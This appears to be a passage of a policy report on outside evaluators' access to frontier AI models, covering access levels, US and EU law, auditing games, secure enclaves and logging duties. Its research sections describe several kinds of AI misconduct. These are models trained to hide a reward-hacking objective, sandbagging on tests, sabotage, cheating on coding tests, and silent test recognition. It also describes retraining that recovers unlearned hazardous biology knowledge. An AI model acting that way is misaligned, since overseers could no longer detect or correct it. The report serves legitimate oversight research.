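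METR negotiated each of these arrangements separately. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, requires all signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows three standards for what is appropriate: best practice (what developers generally accept), the state of the art, and more innovative methods. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most evaluations.

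The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, it recommends giving evaluators internal test results, known vulnerabilities, information about training, and the hidden instructions the developer adds to users' messages. It also recommends letting evaluators retrain the model on their own data if customers can. But an evaluator and a developer can easily disagree about what access is "sufficient".

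Charnock and colleagues try to make these expectations concrete with three access levels, one for each of the Code's standards. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's raw reasoning; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; hidden instructions; brief statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
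| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; probabilities of output words; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and text generation; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations; gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output; retraining towards the evaluator's own objective | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

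For the hypothetical model that refuses 99 percent of requests for help with network attacks, AL1 already includes the version without safety training that the AI Office would want to test. An evaluator needs AL2 to see whether retraining removes the refusals, and AL3 to search the activations for signs that the model is hiding what it can do. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 grey-box access, although it allows some retraining, which other authors reserve for white-box access.

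In January 2026 the paper considered AL2 within the reach of frontier developers. It found no sign that any developer had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, or any access lasting more than 20 business days. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were far longer, but they don't fit on this scale because METR had unusually rich information and didn't query the unreleased models. The paper warns that one kind of access can't replace another. Evaluators will struggle to find a hidden behaviour by reading records, however many they read, if only tests on the model would trigger it.

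Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit can justify. They want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and the division of computing power, with deeper access at higher levels.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one system.
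- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to take the company's word, and covers risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** leaves still fewer assumptions unexamined.
- **AAL-4** gives the auditor enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible. METR's work at Anthropic had features of AAL-2, such as interviews and company-wide data. But it covered only one question, and Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see this kind of information.

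### Should access depend on agreement?

A company may show more to an evaluator who can't fine it. Anthropic gave METR forecasts and internal estimates that its lawyers might have contested if a regulator had demanded them. Agreements can also change quickly. Within a year, METR went from submitting some reports for approval to publishing a study of four companies without their permission. Voluntary evaluators also criticise the companies that give them access. When METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate, it published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report.

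The methods are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. A law that prescribed particular tests today might soon require the wrong ones. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in her own name, also thinks researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see, which is a problem for confidential assessments.

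Access also creates risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and that evaluators who visit several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks would remain if the law required access, so they are a better reason to set security rules for evaluators than to let companies decide who gets access.

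The main weakness of voluntary access is that a company with something to hide can refuse. Under the terms of the February pilot, a company could even have joined and then left unnoticed if it disliked what METR was finding. An evaluator that depends on being invited back also has reason to avoid some disputes, as METR admits it did. Coverage is also incomplete, since METR could test DeepSeek and Qwen models only from outside and after release.

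Secrecy is a better argument against publication than for keeping access voluntary, because a regulator could read sensitive information without publishing it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. EU authorities must keep trade secrets confidential when they receive them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report.

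### What US law requires

American states have so far required developers to publish information and report incidents, but have not given outside evaluators a right of access. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

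New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither law would have required Anthropic to give METR access or to show the state the evidence it redacted.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made a much stronger proposal in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that didn't comply couldn't deploy its system and would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

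At the federal level, the companies have made promises instead. Anthropic and others pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

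This proposal would require every frontier developer to accept an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, including developers that have never invited outside evaluators. It is still an outline, and whoever drafts a bill will have to decide whether companies keep the right to redact the evaluators' findings and whether a government office can read the unredacted version.

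## An experiment: auditing a model with and without its weights and training data

Researchers can measure how much access matters by running an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who haven't been told what it is to find it. The researchers know what the fault is, so they can tell whether an audit succeeded, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. Four teams investigated a model without knowing what its makers had trained it to do.

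### How the researchers planted the aim

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. If the scoring has errors, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such errors and hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the model's training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The training began with invented documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences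 and hide that it was doing so.

The researchers held back the other five as a test, because a model would have a reason to act on them only if it had learned the general aim instead of just memorising the 47 habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public copy from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and it exploited preferences they had held back (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

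To win, a team had to find the aim behind the model's odd habits. A team that noticed the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, for example, also had to work out that it did so to get a higher score from a reward model.

### What the four teams' result supports

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

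Even the inspection of the model's internals drew on the training data. The auditors used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which match a recognisable topic. According to the 2025 replication, the original audit's autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents.

Unusual queries could also expose the aim. When the researchers had the original model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the reward-model preferences. When they had it continue a text about the assistant in the third person, 11.4 percent did. At that rate, 20 attempts have about a 91 percent chance of producing at least one revealing text (1 − 0.886^20 ≈ 0.91). But the auditor has to think of this technique and needs an API that accepts text outside the usual chat format.

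Both tricks almost completely failed on the public copy after its makers had trained it to resist questioning. What auditors can learn by querying a model therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone has trained it not to reveal what they are looking for.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill and luck. If every team had a 75 percent chance of success regardless of its access, exactly one failure would still be the most likely result. The teams can't repeat the game either, because they now know the answer.

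The game also had only one planted flaw, and the training data described it explicitly. A real developer's data is unlikely to contain a study explaining the model's flaws, so the game probably makes searching the data look more useful than it normally is.

### Repeating the audit with AI agents

AI agents can play the game many times, starting afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early theory, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it may succeed less often with an unfamiliar model.

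Tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that agents failed when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on data without the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a tool that doesn't need those documents. One language model translates an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. Agents using this tool and ordinary conversation could identify the hidden aim without any training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations, and found text describing the habit as a known reward-model bias.

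An auditor looking for this fault could therefore use the model's weights instead of its training data. This takes considerable work, because the translator starts as a copy of the audited model and needs its own training. The translator also invents details, and a version trained on a later layer of the model never mentioned reward models.

More data could make an audit worse. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents with all the training data. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

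A fault that nobody planted shows how access to a model's weights and access to its training data can complement each other. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. Researchers checked this theory against the training data and found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

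### Other planted faults

In a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute gave one team five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The team first had 160 person-hours to query the models and read their activations, but couldn't retrain them. It classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

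Retraining exposed one sandbagging model that the team had missed. Its scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single worked example of a test question. The team ran out of time to try this on every model and every test. Retraining also improved some honest models, so a higher score wasn't proof of sandbagging.

Behavioural tests work much better on a model that doesn't hide its fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it. For each audit, an automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Using these, an auditor correctly classified the three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours.

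The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of conversations. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The AuditBench study covers far more cases, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly, with different tools, and could submit ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised the success rate to 58 percent without using the audited model's internals. It had a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

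Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Often the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a theory is easier than thinking of the right one.

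Anthropic found something similar when it tested CHIVE, a method for explaining why a model behaves as it does. AI agents had to judge whether a change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than an agent that saw only the conversation.

Access to internals may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their investigator, and a better one might get more from the same tools. But a regulator that obtains a model's weights shouldn't assume that its staff will find more with them.

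### Tests that modify the model

Retraining is more clearly useful when the auditor knows what to look for. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 versions of one small model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers had made all but one of them, using eight methods for getting the model to "unlearn" dangerous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of specially designed input and six ways of changing the model's weights or activations.

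The table gives the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would give about 25 percent.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

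An auditor who could only query the second model would probably conclude that the knowledge was gone. Retraining on biology papers recovered nearly all of it, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. That is very little for learning a subject from scratch, so the retraining probably restored knowledge the model still had rather than teaching it new facts. Retraining recovered less from the last model, but its writing was often not fluent.

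The stronger of two retraining methods did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a confidential attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using retraining to get a cautious estimate of what attackers might achieve with inputs nobody has invented yet.

The implications for a regulator depend on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so the test reproduces a real threat. Customers of a closed model may only be able to send queries, so some of the recovered knowledge might stay out of their reach. Even then, the developer can't truthfully claim to have removed the knowledge.

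### Where the two arguments about access conflict

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur consider it the necessary minimum. These positions are compatible, and both groups accept that an auditor can't explain a developer's decisions by querying the model. They disagree about how much access an auditor should start with and who has to justify going beyond it.

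Cen and Alur would start with queries. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to inspecting every part. With queries, an auditor can test situations that haven't yet occurred in practice.

They treat the audit as a statistical test to decide whether more access is necessary. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that the hypothetical hiring tool treats men and women alike, and decides what risk of wrongly rejecting that presumption to accept. The auditor can then work out what evidence the test requires. The choice of presumption resembles the burden of proof in court. If the law presumes that the tool is fair, the auditor has to prove bias, and if it presumes the opposite, the provider has to prove fairness.

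This approach suits questions the auditor can state in advance. In the hidden-objective game, the teams didn't know which question to ask, and the training data or the model's internals could suggest one.

Casper and colleagues stress that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. A developer that knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

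An auditor with the weights can calculate attacks, as with the patterned glasses in the stadium example. An auditor without them can calculate attacks on an open model and try them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the best attacks on closed models were found this way, and Cen and Alur also recommend using related open models. But this is only a partial substitute. If an attack found this way fails, the auditor learns little, because one designed for the closed model might have worked.

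Che and colleagues provide the best support for Casper's side, and Casper helped write their paper. The AuditBench results suggest that more access does not necessarily produce a better audit. Access itself does no harm, because an auditor with the weights can still send ordinary queries, but noisy tools can use up limited time.

Cen and Alur now seem too confident that an AI system will behave the same way in an audit as in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched Claude Opus 4.6's activations for signs that it recognised tests, and found them in more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The signs don't prove that recognising a test changed its behaviour, but an auditor who read only its answers wouldn't know to check.

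The EU's rules are better suited to finding some of these faults than others. A notified body can see training data where necessary but gets a model's parameters only as a last resort. Seeing the data first would have worked for the hidden aim, because searching the first-stage data led agents to the invented study almost immediately. It would work less well for the unlearned biology, because the knowledge would seem to be gone when the body queried the model, leaving little reason to ask for more access. For general-purpose models, the Commission's rules expressly list weights but not training data, so the Commission could more easily demand the access needed to repeat Che's tests than the data that revealed the hidden aim.

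## Testing a model or data set without receiving a copy

An assessor who is entitled to examine a model's weights or training data doesn't have to take a copy. EU law lets notified bodies and market surveillance authorities work remotely, but it barely describes the technical means. The table lists five, starting with those that require the most trust in the provider.

| Method | What the assessor can do | What the assessor has to trust |
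|---|---|---|
| Query API | Send inputs and read outputs | The provider, to connect the right system and keep no test questions |
| API that also returns internal values | The same, and study word probabilities or activations | The same |
| Supervised session | Run tests and read files on the provider's machines | The provider, to show the right machines and files |
| Secure enclave | Run agreed code on a model or data set that stays hidden | The chip maker, usually the cloud company, and the code |
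| Zero-knowledge proof | Check that a computation on hidden data gave the stated result | The mathematics, and the provider's choice of data |

The order doesn't reflect how much the assessor learns. An assessor can learn far more from a week with a company's files than from a proof of a single number.

### APIs and supervised sessions

When an assessor tests a model through a query API, the provider keeps the weights, but its servers receive every test question as readable text, and the questions may end up in the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A provider can promise by contract not to store the questions, but the assessor can't easily check that it keeps the promise.

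An API can also return a model's internal values, such as activations, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues call structured access. An assessor of the hypothetical hiring tool could send it 5,000 CVs and check the activations for traces of the applicants' sex. The weights would stay on the provider's servers, but the provider could still read the CVs.

In a supervised session, the assessor works on the provider's machines. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, and document rooms on the company's premises. Apollo Research wants outsiders to test intermediate versions of a model during training, on developer-controlled machines that limit how much data can leave, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

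MINT Research describes how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board the AI agents had used. They did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training because the agreed scope excluded it.

With all three methods, the provider could show assessors a different system from the one its customers use.

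### What a hash can prove

An assessor can check that two files are the same by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from the files' contents. With the widely used hash function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

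Suppose the hiring tool's provider publishes the hash of its weights in March 2027. This is a commitment, because it ties the provider to one exact file without revealing its contents. In 2029 an inspector computes the hash of the weights on the server that ranks applicants. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same.

The provider could also publish a separate hash for each of its 200,000 old applications. An inspector could then pick 500 hashes at random and ask for the matching applications. The provider couldn't substitute edited versions, because their hashes would differ. If the provider has since deleted the applications, the inspector can't recover them from the hashes.

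Short records need extra protection. If a record contains only a name and a yes or no, someone who knows the name can hash both versions and see which one matches the record's hash. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

A matching hash proves that data haven't changed since the provider hashed them, but not that they are complete or of good quality. If the provider removed 3,000 embarrassing applications before computing the hashes, the remaining 197,000 would still match. They would also match if the recruiters' original decisions were biased.

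A mismatch can also be harmless. Saving the weights in another file format changes the hash, even if every applicant's score stays the same. Moving the cut-off for the shortlist doesn't change the hash of the weights, so a useful commitment also has to cover the settings and the surrounding code.

An assessor also needs to know that the hash came from the right file. If the provider computes it alone on its own server, the assessor has only the provider's word for this. An inspector can watch the computation, or the parties can use hardware that computes and signs the hash.

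### One audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing reports. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The company that owns the computer can't read the enclave's memory or secretly replace its software, unless the protection has a flaw or the chip maker helps.

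In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google describes using an enclave to have Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tested on questions the company couldn't see. Google supplied the model, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, supplied the questions, which covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, encrypted the questions and graded the answers.

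Trask and colleagues set out a procedure that, with Google and AVERI as the two parties, works as follows:

1. The parties agree to work together and gather their models, questions and code.
2. One of them starts an enclave at a cloud company and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. The chip signs a report with the hashes of the software that the enclave has loaded. The report also contains a new encryption key and a random number chosen by the party requesting it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each party checks the hashes against those of the software it has agreed to trust.
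4. If necessary, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's material.
5. Google uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. AVERI uploads the encrypted questions and its test code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
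7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

The code review in step 6 matters because the hardware can't distinguish a legitimate test result from stolen data. If both parties approved a test program that printed the weights as its "result", the enclave would run it.

AVERI received the model's answers but not its weights. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for the procedure. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

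Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between the procedure and the pilot. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash.

The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the report on the software. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here, the cloud company was Google, which wasn't supposed to see the questions. The pilot made it much harder for Google to read them, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the procedure is meant to require.

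### What enclave audits cost

An earlier pilot avoided this overlap by using Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 test, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Neither side risked any secrets, because the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology data set in place of the institute's confidential questions.

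Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, about 4 percent. Writing and approving the test took the rest, and these steps were also the bottleneck in the 2026 pilot. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such audits more than computing does. They put the enclave's slowdown at under 5 percent, but this figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not their own measurements.

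Reviewing the software that protects a model or data set during an audit can take far longer than the audit itself. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a system for running AI on private data. Ten consultants did the work remotely, and their review did not cover the confidential-computing platform based on AMD's chips.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed costs, based on running three standard benchmarks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. This type of enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

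| | Enclave without a GPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | about 15 hours | about 8 minutes |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor. Even without an enclave, that processor cost nearly 22 times as much as the GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to cost about five times the ordinary amount, which is still much more than NVIDIA's figure suggests.

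The accuracy figures differ partly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit in the enclave's memory. Their design lets an enclave do the compression and sign the hashes of both versions. This proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that testing the compressed model is a fair test of the full one.

Large models pose a similar problem for GPU enclaves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but frontier models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. The US standards agency NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

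Demand for such methods is likely to grow. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that rules like this require audits to be secure but give little detail on how to secure them.

### Private data sets

The same methods work for data. In 2023, outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study the French video platform Dailymotion's private records of which videos it had shown to users, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025).

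An enclave could also help the notified body that isn't allowed to see the ethnic labels on the stadium system's test photographs. If the body's test program ran in an enclave instead of on the provider's servers, the enclave would sign the totals together with the hashes of the program and the data. The body would then know exactly which files produced the totals, but not whether the labels were correct.

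Someone would also have to check each program before it runs. If the body asked for totals for 300 people and then for the same group without one of them, the difference would reveal that person's label.

### Linking the audit to everyday use

An enclave audit proves that a particular model got a certain result. Schnabl and colleagues add a second enclave to show that customers get the same model. The audit enclave publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When the provider later loads a model to serve customers, the second enclave computes the model's hash and shuts down if it doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signature that links it to the audited model.

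With the hiring tool, this would let a rejected applicant prove to a regulator that the audited model produced a particular score. But the provider would have to run the tool in enclaves all the time and pay any extra cost.

AI companies already have another reason to run models in enclaves, which can keep customers' prompts private. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. If the provider also publishes its source code and keeps the signed hardware reports in a public log, an auditor can later check which code ran on a given day.

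Enclaves have had security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that bypassed the protection with manipulated memory or malicious interruptions. They suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so each reader can choose which signature to trust. But this increases the risk to the weights and questions, because breaking any one enclave would expose them.

Miller also describes a recent campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. This is a reason to check such services independently, though it doesn't establish that anyone broke an enclave.

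### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider runs an agreed program on its secret data and publishes the result with a short proof that it ran the program correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or trusting a chip maker.

To make this possible, software translates the program into equations between whole numbers. If the program divides *a* by *c* and rounds to the nearest whole number *b*, the equation is 2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, where *r* must be at least 0 and less than 2*c*. For 7 divided by 3, this gives 17 = 6*b* + *r*. Only *b* = 2 works, with *r* = 5, because *b* = 1 would make *r* too large and *b* = 3 would make it negative. The proof shows that the provider has numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing the numbers. A neural network requires a vast number of equations, so the proofs are slow to produce.

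*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage audit that uses such proofs. The provider first publishes hashes of its training examples and final weights, with a proof that training on those examples produced those weights. Hashes alone can't establish this link. The assessor then sends a question written as a program, and the provider returns the answer with a second proof.

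The researchers tried this on small image classifiers and a film recommender with 6,040 users. For one image, it took between 48 and 328 seconds to prove a single training step, depending on the numerical precision, and about a hundredth of a second to check the proof. They estimated what several audits would cost in rented computing power:

- Checking whether the recommender ranked a film lower than it should cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 for one within 1 point.
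- Checking 1,020 training images for resemblance to a copyright holder's work cost $108, or about 10 cents an image.
- Measuring how the recommendations would change under different training cost $8,456, because the provider had to prove two complete training runs.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say the method has two main limits. It reveals the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, and it doesn't detect manipulated training data. For example, the hiring tool's provider could prove that it trained the tool on exactly the 200,000 applications it committed to, but not that it chose them honestly.

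*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concluded in April that proofs for large language models with tens of billions of parameters still required too much computing to be practical. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence they can check again later, and enclaves when the parties trust the hardware. If the hiring tool has a small model of its own, a proof might be feasible, but if it runs on a large language model, an enclave is more realistic.

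Another technique lets a model compute directly on encrypted questions. According to De Poorter (2026), *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, the company Belfort released a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 30 November 2026 that works this way at two tokens per second. At that speed, a test of 100,000 tokens would take about 14 hours. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* ran the same model about as fast. An assessor could keep the questions secret without trusting a chip maker, but the encryption alone wouldn't prove which model had answered.

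## Logs and monitoring records from systems in use

Tests before sale can miss a failure that happens every day once a system is in wide use. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and an assessor tests it on *n* cases chosen at random from those it will handle in practice, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a system that fails once in 10,000 uses, that chance is 63 percent with 10,000 tests and reaches 95 percent with about 30,000. At a million uses a day, the same system would fail about 100 times a day.

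An assessor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, because setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Testing before sale can miss faults if the test cases don't resemble real ones. If the hypothetical hiring tool misreads CVs that applicants photograph with their phones, and the test set contains no such CVs, testing won't expose the fault. Employers will receive these CVs once they use the tool, but the errors will be hard to notice because a wrongful rejection looks like any other. An employer with 500 applicants a month would see a one-in-10,000 failure about once every 20 months. Across 1,200 such employers, there would be about 60 failures a month, so anyone who can see all their records has a much better chance of finding a pattern.

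### The chain of records in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer follow how the system is working. The Act doesn't list these events for most systems, so a hiring tool might log each CV with its score, the cut-off and the software version, or only a time, an applicant number and an outcome.

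The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The hypothetical stadium system would have to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the faces for which it found a match, and who checked the results. It wouldn't have to log what those people concluded, but an assessor could compare the logged faces with the database again and count the false alarms. The assessor couldn't use these minimum records to check the provider's other claim, that the system catches 98 percent of banned visitors, because they leave out every face that produced no match.

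The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 19* page summarises the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's. The six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, so another law could shorten or lengthen it. By comparison, a provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years.

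Under Article 21(2), a provider must give an authority access to logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Unlike with source code, the authority doesn't have to try other methods first.

Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to collect and analyse data from deployers and other sources on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can compare it with what the provider did. If the plan for the hiring tool includes a quarterly comparison with recruiters' verdicts, the authority can ask for each quarterly report. The original Act required a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027.

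| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
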